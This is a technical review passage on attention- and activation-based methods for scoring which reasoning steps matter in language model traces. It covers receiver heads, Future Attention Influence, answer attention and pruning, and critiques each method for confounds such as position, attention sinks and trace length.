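Some tokens receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Researchers call them attention sinks, and the most common one is the first token of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) relates this to the one-way flow of attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gets no information from other tokens, but every later token can attend to it. A head's attention weights must also sum to 1, so some tokens receive attention even when none are useful to the head.

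The first tokens normally belong to the prompt, so a ranking of reasoning steps already leaves them out, but they can still distort it. If one later token gives the first token 0.9 of its attention and another gives it 0.5, they have 0.1 and 0.5 left for everything else, so the second one counts up to five times as much in the average. A researcher could rescale each row so that the attention to the trace sums to 1, but this would amplify rows in which the head hardly attended to the trace.

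Sinks can also appear within the trace. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for competition problems. In one example, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks are usually uninformative tokens. They last for 2 to 22 layers and draw significant attention, though less than the first token. They were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after training on large amounts of mathematical text, so reasoning models are especially likely to have them.

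Wong and colleagues measure the strength of a sink by averaging the attention a token receives from itself and all later tokens. This is essentially forward attention for a single token, so a high score alone doesn't distinguish an important token from a sink. A single sink can also dominate a sentence's score. If the last token of a 4,200-token trace spread its attention evenly, each token would receive about 0.00024. In a sentence of 29 tokens, a sink that receives 0.05 raises the mean to at least 0.0017, about seven times that even share.

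Other properties do distinguish sinks. Their value vectors are unusually short, so attending to them adds little to the residual stream. Weighting attention by the length of the value vector would therefore reduce their scores. Their hidden states also point in almost the same direction as the first token's hidden state. Wong and colleagues detect sinks by checking whether the cosine similarity between these hidden states exceeds 0.95. A researcher can use the same test to drop the columns of sink tokens before pooling.

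Whether to exclude punctuation is harder to decide. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, observed that commas, full stops and line breaks consistently draw extra attention in many layers and heads. They suspect that the model gathers information from the preceding text at these boundaries and makes it available to later tokens. If so, excluding punctuation would remove part of what the score is meant to measure. Computing the ranking with and without punctuation at least shows how much this choice changes it.

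### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues look for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. For each head and each trace, they compute $P_{\text{mean}}$ for every pair of sentences. They then take the mean of each sentence's column, counting only readers at least four sentences away. This gives every head one score per sentence. A receiver head has a few very high scores and many low ones, a pattern they measure by kurtosis:

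$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F_s-\bar F}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $F_s$ is the head's score for sentence $s$, and $\bar F$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its $n$ scores. The fourth power makes a few large deviations count far more than many small ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If half of the sentences share one score and half share another, the kurtosis is 1. If one sentence in 100 has a high score and the other 99 share the same low score, the kurtosis is 98.

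The value of 98 doesn't depend on the size of the one high score, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the scale. A head that gives one sentence 0.0002 and the others 0.0001 has the same kurtosis as one that gives one sentence 0.02 and the others 0.0001. So kurtosis can select heads that give very little attention to the trace. Kurtosis does depend on the trace's length, since one high score among ten sentences gives a kurtosis of only 8.1.

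The researchers averaged each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces and selected the heads with the highest averages. They used the top 16 of the model's 1,920 heads in their main analysis, and the top 32 or 64 in others. A sentence's receiver-head score is its average score in the selected heads.

Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated at $r=0.67$ with scores from the other half, so the heads that narrow their attention are largely the same across problems. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Much of the agreement must therefore come from something that heads in general respond to, which could be importance but could also be position or sinks.

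Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention from receiver heads, and computation received very little. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same three types also received more attention than computation and recalled facts. The researchers used the top 64 heads for that model because the differences were clearer than with 16.

The ranking of types resembles the one from counterfactual importance, except for self-checking, which had low importance under resampling. Checks tend to come in the second half of a trace, close to all the sentences that can attend to them, so their position may explain some of the attention they receive. It is also possible that the model uses the checks in later sentences but would have reached the same answer without them.

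Secondary sinks might also explain some of the high scores. Receiver heads were more common in the later layers of the Qwen-based model, and Wong and colleagues found sinks emerging at layer 22 of 48 in a DeepSeek model of the same size. The Llama-based model showed no such increase, and Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in Llama 3.1, from which it derives. Recomputing the kurtosis without the sink tokens would test this explanation.

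Bogdan and colleagues also ran the base version of Qwen-14B, without the reasoning training, on the same traces. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. This could mean that reasoning training teaches a model to focus on key sentences, but the researchers call that conclusion tenuous because they saw no such difference with the Llama model. Training that strengthens attention sinks could also produce a similar result.

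Receiver-head scores correlate weakly with the effects measured by resampling, and zeroing enough receiver heads lowers accuracy, but neither finding separates a sentence's importance from its position. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper by other researchers on making it harder to train other models on a model's reasoning traces, nevertheless uses receiver heads to choose which sentences to treat as influential.

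### Future Attention Influence

Li and colleagues select heads by how far back each head attends. For each head, they compute the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. The 30 percent of heads with the longest distances form the global group, and the 30 percent with the shortest form the local group. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token also has a long average distance, so this rule can classify it as global even though it attends to little of the trace.

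Future Attention Influence (FAI) is forward attention for a single token, averaged over the global heads. If $\bar a^{\text{glob}}_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in those heads, then

$$\text{FAI}_j=\frac{1}{|T(j)|}\sum_{i\in T(j)}\bar a^{\text{glob}}_{ij}$$

where $T(j)$ is a window of later tokens. For training, the window covers tokens from 10 to 100 places after $j$.

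A second score measures how far back a token looks. Windowed Average Attention Distance (WAAD) uses the local heads and counts any distance above $W=10$ as 10:

$$\text{WAAD}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\bar a^{\text{loc}}_{ij}\,\min(i-j,\,W)$$

Suppose the word "So" at the start of s3 gives 0.4 of its attention to the token just before it and 0.6 to tokens more than ten places back. Its WAAD is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4. If the multiplication sign later in s3 gives 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to distant ones, its WAAD is 1.9.

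In solutions that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote for grade-school math problems, WAAD tended to peak where a new phrase or step began, and the model was less certain about its next token at these peaks. About 53 percent of FAI peaks fell at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Li and colleagues interpret this as a repeating pattern in which the model first attends to earlier text to plan the next piece, then writes an "anchor" token that later tokens keep attending to. About 61 percent of receiver-head peaks overlapped with FAI peaks from the global heads, compared with 22 percent expected by chance.

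The researchers noticed that tokens with high FAI became more frequent towards the final answer, and suggested that the model was consolidating its earlier reasoning. The increase could instead be an effect of position, because the window for this analysis ran from each token to the end of the response, so late tokens could receive attention only from nearby tokens.

They also tested FAI by replacing tokens on 70 problems. They swapped a token for another to which the model assigned a high probability at that point, then let the model continue. They measured the overlap between the new and original continuations as the number of distinct content words in both, divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 0.534 when they replaced high-FAI tokens and 0.631 when they replaced low-FAI tokens. In 87 percent of trials, the high-FAI replacement changed the text more.

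This is hard to interpret because the meaning of the replacement words, rather than attention, could explain the result. In one example, the problem asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days, and the model begins its solution by restating the question. Replacing "much" with "long" in that sentence made the model work out how many days of yogurt 50 dollars would buy, and the overlap fell to 0.255. Replacing "over" with "in", at a low-FAI token, left the rest of the text unchanged. Replacing "much" with "long" changes the question, while "over 30 days" and "in 30 days" mean the same. A better comparison would match the replacements for how much they change the meaning. The overlap also captures changes in wording that need not affect the answer. Replacing "much" with "many" reduced it to 0.383, but the answer was still 75 dollars.

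### Using attention to steer training

FAI and WAAD are mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the behaviour behind correct answers more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. All tokens in a response share that advantage, so a crucial step gets no more credit than a filler word.

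Li and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1.5 at selected tokens. One rule selects the 40 percent of tokens with the highest FAI. Another selects the tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next, which mark the start of a phrase. A third combines the two scores and, if a high-FAI token follows almost automatically from the words just before it, moves part of its extra credit back to the token that introduced the phrase. They also multiply negative advantages, so the selected tokens in wrong answers get a larger penalty.

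With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 39.4 under plain GRPO to 42.1 with the FAI rule and 43.2 with the combined rule. Giving the extra credit to random tokens produced 39.6, so the gain didn't come simply from increasing the advantage. Giving it to the 40 percent of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the score to 33.1. The extra pass to obtain the attention weights took about 2 to 3 percent of each training step's time.

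The experiments also compared several of the choices in the formula for forward attention. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base with the FAI rule:

| Heads | Window of readers, in tokens after the scored token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no attention score | | 37.1 |
| Global heads | 10 to 100 | 38.2 |
| All heads | 10 to 100 | 36.7 |
| Global heads | 0 to 100 | 34.8 |
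| Global heads | 10 to the end | 37.4 |

Without a minimum distance, the method did worse than plain GRPO. Averaging over all heads also removed the benefit. With the combined rule, attention from the middle third of the layers gave 39.2, compared with 35.1 for layers from the whole model and 36.4 for the top third. In the Qwen-based model, by contrast, receiver heads were most common in late layers. Most of the differences are only a few points and have no error bars, so settings with close scores could change order in a repeat.

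*Attention as a Compass* also uses forward attention in training, but uses it to decide where to explore. It samples new continuations from steps with high scores, many of which involve planning or checking.

Better training results are evidence that attention scores contain useful information about which tokens to reinforce, but they don't establish that a particular step caused an answer. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, describing their scores as filtered signals, not complete causal accounts of the reasoning.

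### Attention to the steps a deduction uses

Another way to check forward attention is to use problems where the dependencies between steps are known. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, did this with CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships with annotated reasoning paths. They gave the model all the correct earlier steps and measured its attention as it moved on to the next one. They compared the average attention to the steps the next deduction relied on, which they call grounded steps, with the average for the other steps.

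Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct both attended significantly more to the grounded steps. This held with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the model to name its sources, as in "From Step-1 and Step-2". The result with the ordinary prompt is more informative, because a model that has to write a step's number may attend to that step just to copy the number.

The comparison doesn't control for distance. If deductions often build on the step just before them, a general preference for recent text would also produce higher attention to grounded steps. Comparing grounded and other steps at the same distance would separate the two explanations. A difference in averages also doesn't show how often the step with the most attention is the right one. And the annotations record what the next step uses, which may differ from what determines the final answer.

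Wang and colleagues use this kind of attention to guide a search. The model proposes several candidates for the next step, and the search favours those that attend to underused steps, meaning the latest step and any whose conclusions have barely reappeared in the text. When they added this rule to a search that already filtered out repetition, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 45.1 to 46.6 percent on 204 logic problems and from 32.1 to 33.6 percent on 280 questions from various subjects. The gains amount to three more correct answers on the first set and four on the second, too few to rule out chance.

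## Scoring steps by the attention the answer gives them

Answer attention measures how much the tokens of the final answer attend to each reasoning step. To compute it, a researcher takes $P_{\text{mean}}$ with the answer in place of the later step and averages over the chosen heads:

$$G(s)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j\in s}a^{h}_{ij}$$

Here $Y$ is the set of answer tokens, $H$ is the set of heads, and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in step $s$. The invented shares below show how much of the answer's attention goes to each step in the pens example. The rest goes to the question and to the answer itself.

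| Step | Share of the answer's attention | Tokens | Share per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.004 |
| s2 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.010 |
| s3 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.035 |
| s4 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.0125 |

The score is the share per token, so s3 ranks first, followed by s4, s2 and s1. Steps s1 and s2 have equal total shares, but s2 scores higher because it is shorter.

With answer attention, the same answer tokens can attend to every step, so early steps don't score higher just because more tokens follow them, as they can with forward attention. The last step also gets a score. But attention sinks and the closeness of late steps to the answer can still distort the ranking. Answer attention also takes less memory to compute. With 300 answer tokens and a trace of 10,000 tokens, the relevant part of one head's attention matrix has 3 million weights, compared with 100 million for the whole trace.

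### Which tokens count as the answer

After the trace, a reasoning model usually writes a closing text that restates the solution and ends with the result, often in a box. $Y$ can be the whole closing text or only the result. Suppose the pens model closes with "12 pens make 4 groups, so they cost 8 dollars." If the 4 attends mostly to s2, and the 8 to s3 or s4, then averaging over the whole sentence gives s2 some credit, while using only the 8 gives it very little.

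Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied how attention moves while a model writes its closing text. For each closing token $i$, they rescale the attention to the trace so that it sums to 1, and compute its average position, the centroid:

$$c_i=\sum_j t_j\,\tilde a_{ij}$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the rescaled weight and $t_j$ is the position of trace token $j$ as a fraction of the trace's length. If the pens answer spreads its attention evenly within each step, its centroid is 0.56, near the end of s3.

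As three models wrote the closing text of correct solutions, the centroid of attention in their middle-to-late layers moved forward through the trace. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few places, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. A score based on the whole closing text therefore gives weight to steps from all parts of the trace, while a score based on the final number mostly reflects where the centroid ends up.

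The forward movement was much more common in correct solutions. Three annotators judged 200 solutions that R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote to grade-school problems, and found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 wrong ones. They disagreed on the other three of the 200. This doesn't show that forward movement leads to right answers, because an easy problem may produce both a tidy trace and a right answer. In one unusual case, the trace reached the right result after many reconsiderations, but the closing text gave a wrong one. The attention in that case was spread widely, with no forward movement.

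Chen and colleagues also used their attention measures to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector was the average activations of right solutions with orderly attention minus those of wrong solutions with disorderly attention. The best vector raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 85.8 to 88.4 percent. The same method without the attention measures reached 87.5 percent, so most of the gain came from contrasting right solutions with wrong ones.

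### Reasoning-focus heads

One way to choose heads is to take those through which the answer attends most to the trace. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on its outputs). They used 100 responses per model to MATH-500 problems and another 100 to WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

Averaged over all heads and layers, the closing text attended substantially to the trace, but more to itself. The ten heads that attended most to the trace, which the researchers call reasoning-focus heads, were mainly in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. Eight of the ten were the same for mathematics and for user requests.

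Total attention to the trace can, however, mislead. Some heads in the earliest layers also scored high, but they spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens. A head that attends evenly to 5,000 tokens gives 80 percent of its attention to a trace of 4,000 tokens but is useless for ranking the steps. Researchers should therefore also check that a head's attention differs between steps.

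The middle-layer heads did show a pattern. They attended to the start of the trace when the closing text began, and their attention then moved forward through the trace, as in the later study by Chen and colleagues. It often stopped near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to follow a finished solution. Some heads also followed several parts of the trace at once, which may have been alternative solutions or checks.

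Zhang and colleagues used one of these heads to investigate a mistake. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression and give the result as $Ar^2+Br+C$. The right answer was $6r^2-4r-24$, but the model wrote that C was 0. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words, but a head in layer 16 attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0, which suggests that the model had confused the coefficient of $r^3$ with C. The same head also attended to the correct value, −24, so its attention alone couldn't be used to predict which of the two numbers the model would use.

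### Changing the activations of a stated result

Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the trace's content. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. After filtering, 67 pairs remained for the 7-billion-parameter model, 59 for the Llama-based one and 22 for the smallest model.

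The model wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The researchers gave both traces the same concluding phrase, apart from the result, and padded them to equal length. They then copied the residual stream at one token from the pentagon run to the hexagon run, one layer at a time. The outcome is the difference $D$ between the model's scores for 5 and 6 as the next token, rescaled as follows:

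$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{hexagon}}}{D_{\text{pentagon}}-D_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it shifted the model's preference all the way to its value in the pentagon run.

Patching the result stated in the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues describe as highly effective at flipping the answer. Whether an effect of 0.5 flips the answer depends on the starting values of $D$. If $D$ is 4 in the pentagon run and −4 in the hexagon run, the patch brings $D$ to 0, a tie. If the values are 6 and −2, the patch brings $D$ to 2, and the model answers 5.

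The effect of patching the trace token fell in later layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. The information therefore seems to move from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. But the patch replaced the residual stream at a token, not the output of those heads, so other heads could have carried the information.

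The experiment is good evidence that these models use a result stated at the end of the trace. It doesn't test the steps that produced the result, because the patched token belonged to the concluding phrase. The questions were also very simple and had only two possible answers.

### Heads chosen with labelled steps

*ATTNPO* selects attention heads by how well they separate useful steps from redundant ones. The researchers took 300 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model nearly always solved, and split each trace at phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore". GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled every step as necessary, redundant or uncertain, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed.

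For each head, a step's score is the total attention it receives from all tokens of the closing text, divided by the step's length. Averaging over the closing text instead of summing would give the same ranking within a trace, because it would divide every score by the same number. The head's ranking accuracy is measured on pairs of one necessary and one redundant step, as the share of pairs in which the necessary step scores higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

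The best head's ranking accuracy was 95 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one, while most heads did no better than guessing. The good heads were mainly in middle-to-late layers. Combining several helped only slightly, so the method uses the top three, which are all in layer 22 in the larger model. The heads' accuracies changed little over 1,000 training steps, with correlations of at least 0.88 between the model before and after.

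These figures measure agreement with language models that judged the text by reading it. Du and colleagues found that such judgements are a poor guide to which steps change the outcome. The problems were also easy, and discarding disputed steps removed the hardest cases. Position or opening words might explain part of the high accuracy, because redundant steps often recheck a finished solution and so tend to come late and begin with words such as "Wait". Comparing the attention scores with a ranking by position or opening word alone would show how much the scores add.

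In training, *ATTNPO* compares each step's score with a threshold:

$$S_{\text{base}}=p^{2}\,\frac{|F|}{|o|}$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of tokens in the closing text, $|o|$ is the number in the whole response, and $p$ is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were correct. The fraction $|F|/|o|$ is roughly the attention each token would receive if the closing text spread its attention evenly over the response. If the closing text takes up 300 tokens of a 3,000-token response, the threshold is 0.1 when the model always solves the problem and 0.025 when it solves it half the time. The method treats fewer steps as redundant on harder problems.

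The training adjusts the advantage of each step in a correct response. If the response has a positive advantage, steps that score below the threshold get less credit. If it has a negative advantage, usually because it is longer than other correct responses, steps that score above the threshold get no penalty.

On six sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model's responses became 61 percent shorter and its average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 61.8 percent. Most of this improvement came from the reward for short, correct responses. With that reward but no attention scores, accuracy reached 62.2 percent and the average length fell from 8,005 to 4,046 tokens. Adding the attention scores reduced the average length to 3,114 tokens. In the larger model, adding the scores shortened responses by another 31 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

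### Pruning with one layer

In *ThoughtFold*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use answer attention to decide which steps to try removing. They start from a trace that led to a right answer and look for the shortest opening that is enough to answer correctly. To test an opening, they end the reasoning there, sample four answers and require at least three to be right. They then rank the steps in that opening by answer attention in the model's middle layer and search for the smallest share of top-ranked steps that passes the same test.

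Each attempt produces a training example that teaches the model to prefer the shorter trace if it works and the longer one if it fails. When the shorter trace works, training penalises the removed steps and encourages the step that followed the gap. The method combines this training with GRPO.

Across four models and five sets of problems, the method shortened responses by 39 to 56 percent and raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points. The researchers also tested parts of the method separately on Qwen3-8B:

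| Training method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 77.08 | 9,932 |
| Shortening the end only | 78.68 | 6,628 |
| Also removing random steps | 77.90 | 6,511 |
| Also removing steps by attention, first layer | 78.72 | 5,899 |
| Also removing steps by attention, middle layer | 79.00 | 5,874 |
| Also removing steps by attention, last layer | 78.85 | 5,911 |

Shortening the end, which doesn't use attention, accounts for 81 percent of the saving over GRPO. Removing some of the remaining steps saves another 754 tokens when they are chosen by middle-layer attention, compared with 117 when they are chosen at random.

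The choice of layer hardly matters. Liu and colleagues chose the middle layer because early layers tend to reflect local word patterns and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. But using the first layer saved nearly as much, with accuracy only 0.28 points lower. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. The ranking may also be useful because it reflects something simple that even the first layer responds to, such as position or wording. Removing steps by position alone would test this.

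FROST (2026) also uses attention to filter out reasoning steps. Liu and colleagues report that it found a small subset of steps receives most of the attention while the model writes its answer, and they cite this finding in support of their own method. Concentrated attention makes steps easier to rank, but it can also come from attention sinks.

### Late restatements

Answer attention can give a low score to the step that produced the result, because the answer may take the result from a later restatement. Suppose the pens trace had a fifth step, "So the answer is 8.", with 6 tokens. If this step received 0.30 of the answer's attention and the share of s3 fell to 0.15, the fifth step would score 0.05 and s3 would score 0.015. The restatement would rank first, although removing it would not change the answer. Dividing by length makes the problem worse, since restatements are often short.

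Liu and colleagues partly avoid this by trimming the end of the trace before computing the scores. In the original pens trace, the model almost always answers 8 once it has written s3, so trimming would remove the check in s4. This helps with repetition at the end of a trace, but not with steps that affect the answer through other steps. The plan in s1 gets the least attention from the answer, 0.004 per token, but it raises the chance of a right answer more than any other step when the model is free to continue.

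The same problem would probably arise with sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which proposes converting the number to decimal, because the model needs little from that sentence to write the answer once the trace contains the result. Answer attention is therefore better for estimating a step's direct effect on the answer, with the rest of the trace held fixed, than its total effect.

### Attention to a shuffled trace

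The answer might also attend to the trace regardless of what the trace contains. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this by putting the sentences of a trace in random order. They measured attention from the final answer token to the original and shuffled traces, with 50 examples for each of five tasks. The gap between the two, in percentage points, was as follows:

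| Task | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Common-sense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

They interpret gaps of at least 7 points as a sign that the model responds to the meaning of the trace, and smaller gaps as a sign that it attends to the trace's position. By this criterion, the two larger models respond to meaning on every task except the medical questions, and the smallest model doesn't respond to meaning on any task. The 7-point threshold comes from a break in these same results, so it isn't an independent standard.

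The absolute size of the gaps is hard to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty calculate them from a "drop" in attention, and one of the underlying values is negative, so the values can't simply be shares of attention. But for Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, the measure was 26 percent with the original trace and 19 percent with the shuffled one, so most of it didn't depend on sentence order.

A model can use the content of the trace and still show a small gap, because shuffling keeps every sentence, including the one that states the result. A head that attends to the result can still do so after shuffling. The smallest model had a gap of zero on grade-school mathematics, yet removing a sentence changed its answer 55 percent of the time. Replacing the trace with one from another problem would be a stronger test of whether the model uses the content.

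The test also compares attention to the trace as a whole, and two traces can receive the same total attention even if it goes to different sentences. A more relevant test for a ranking of steps would move each sentence to another place and check whether it keeps its score. If the scores depend on position rather than on the sentences, the ranking contains little information about the steps.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that the final answer token gives 29 percent of its attention to the trace and 71 percent to the question. These figures come from a different model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, and only 15 grade-school problems. The paper describes the 29 percent as largely positional based on the shuffling test, but that test didn't include this model.

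The split also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding of relatively little attention to the question in the same model. They averaged over the whole closing text, used harder problems, and counted the first token, an attention sink, separately. The shares of 29 and 71 percent add up to 100, so if they include attention to the first token, it was probably counted in the question's share.

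### Accuracy after pruning

One argument for using answer attention to score steps is that models keep their accuracy when researchers use it to remove steps. Liu and colleagues make a modest version of this argument. They use attention to choose candidates for removal, then decide whether to remove them by testing whether the model still answers correctly. They don't assume that attention explains all the dependencies in the reasoning.

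This is a sound way to shorten traces, but the test protects accuracy even if the ranking is bad. A bad ranking would lead to more rejected candidates and longer traces, but not necessarily to wrong answers. The number of steps removed is therefore a better measure of the ranking than the remaining accuracy, and on that measure attention beat random selection. Random selection is hard to beat when most steps are redundant, as they were in the traces that Nikankin and colleagues pruned.

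Successful pruning is also evidence mainly about the low-scoring steps. It shows that the model can do without them as long as the rest of the text remains. The high-scoring steps could still include restatements that the model doesn't need.

*ATTNPO* tests the ranking on hard competition problems, using traces that had led to a right answer. The researchers removed either the 30 percent of steps with the highest scores or the 30 percent with the lowest, then asked the model for a final solution. Removing the high-scoring steps lowered pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right, while removing the low-scoring steps changed it little.

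Pass@32 is a lenient measure, because a model that is right in only 20 percent of its attempts still has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in 32. Removing the low-scoring steps could therefore have made single attempts much less reliable without affecting pass@32. For the same reason, the fall in pass@32 after removing the high-scoring steps is strong evidence that the model needed something in them. It may have needed the statement of the result, since removing every copy of the result forces the model to work it out again.

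## Scoring steps by activations: change, gradients and probes

Researchers also score steps by the model's hidden states. The simplest such score is activation change, based on the assumption that an important step causes a large change in the hidden state.

The term covers three measurements. Comparing the average hidden states of neighbouring steps gives each step a score without an experiment. Following the hidden state over a whole trace gives only one score for the trace. Removing a step and measuring how far the later activations shift is an intervention.

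### Distance between neighbouring steps

To compute the distance at layer $\ell$, a researcher averages the hidden states $h_{\ell,i}$ over the tokens of each step and compares the average with that of the step before:

$$\bar h_\ell(s)=\frac1{|s|}\sum_{i\in s}h_{\ell,i},\qquad \Delta_\ell(s_k)=\lVert\bar h_\ell(s_k)-\bar h_\ell(s_{k-1})\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For the first step, the question replaces $s_{k-1}$.

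The usual alternative is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It ignores the length of the vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 0. The choice matters most when a researcher averages the distances over layers. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and the last layers dominate the average Euclidean distance.

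Cosine distance puts all layers on the same scale, but it can be small even when two states differ in an important way. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear map to convert one model's hidden states into another's. The converted states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones. On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, classifiers recognised important steps with 77 to 81 percent accuracy from the real states and 50 to 69 percent from the converted ones, so the small remaining difference contained much of the information they needed.

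In the pens example, suppose the distances are 4, 6, 5 and 9. The table compares them with how much each step raises the chance of the answer 8.

| Step | Distance from the text before it | Rise if forced to answer | Rise if free to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| s2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| s3 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| s4 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The check in s4 ranks first because the text changes direction there, from calculating to reviewing the work in words. But the check doesn't raise the chance of answering 8 by either measure. The plan in s1 ranks last because it is still close to the question, although it matters most when the model is free to continue.

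A new topic or a change of style, such as a switch from symbols to words, can produce a large distance whether or not the step matters. Short steps also tend to produce larger distances, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. If the hidden states of all tokens scattered independently around the same mean, the expected squared distance between two steps would be proportional to $1/|s|+1/|t|$. This sum is 0.30 for s2 and s3, which have 5 and 10 tokens, and 0.15 for s3 and s4, which have 10 and 20. Noise alone would therefore make the distance for s3 about 1.4 times that for s4.

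One way to check for such effects is to compute the same distances from the token vectors that enter the first layer. These distances depend only on which tokens a step contains. If they rank the steps the same way, the later layers have added little to the ranking.

A small distance is also ambiguous. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) measures redundancy by the average semantic cosine similarity between neighbouring windows of a trace, and takes high similarity as a sign of slow progress. But it warns that coherent reasoning needs some similarity, and that very low similarity may indicate an abrupt jump.

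### The path across a trace

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, follow the hidden state from the beginning of a trace to the end. They cut the trace into segments of 500 tokens, regardless of where steps begin, and average the hidden states in each segment. If $\tilde h^{(n)}$ is the average for segment $n$ of $N$ at one layer, then $u=\tilde h^{(N)}-\tilde h^{(1)}$ is the overall movement and $v_n=\tilde h^{(n)}-\tilde h^{(n-1)}$ is the movement from one segment to the next. The three scores, each averaged over layers, are

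$$\text{Net}=\frac{\lVert u\rVert_2}{N},\qquad \text{Cumulative}=\sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_n\rVert_2,\qquad \text{Aligned}=\frac1{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(v_n,u)$$

Suppose a two-dimensional hidden state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). It ends 5 away from where it started, and dividing by the three segments gives a net change of 5/3, or about 1.67. The cumulative change is the total length of the two movements, 3 + 4 = 7. The movements have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the overall direction, so the aligned change is their average, 0.7.

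The researchers tested whether these scores distinguish traces that end in right answers from those that end in wrong ones, using three reasoning models on science, mathematics and route-planning problems. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right trace scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. For a score based on the size of the change from layer to layer, it averaged only 0.58 and varied more between models and problem sets.

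Traces with correct answers had higher net change and aligned change than traces with wrong answers, but lower cumulative change, which is the total movement between neighbouring segments. The cumulative change result fits poorly with the idea that large movements mark important reasoning.

All three scores also depend on trace length. If the movements between segments were equally long and unrelated in direction, a trace of 50 segments would have 5.4 times the cumulative change of a trace of 10 segments. Its net change would be 0.14 times the length of one movement instead of 0.30, and its aligned change would be 0.14 instead of 0.33. The scores would therefore favour short traces, which often have right answers, even if the hidden states contained no information about the reasoning. As evidence that length does not explain their results, the researchers found that taking the shortest of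 five answers was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote, while selecting by their scores was 2.6 points more accurate. But selecting by the scores used thresholds set on problems with known answers, and fell back on the majority vote when no trace passed. A fairer test would set thresholds for length in the same way and use the same fallback.

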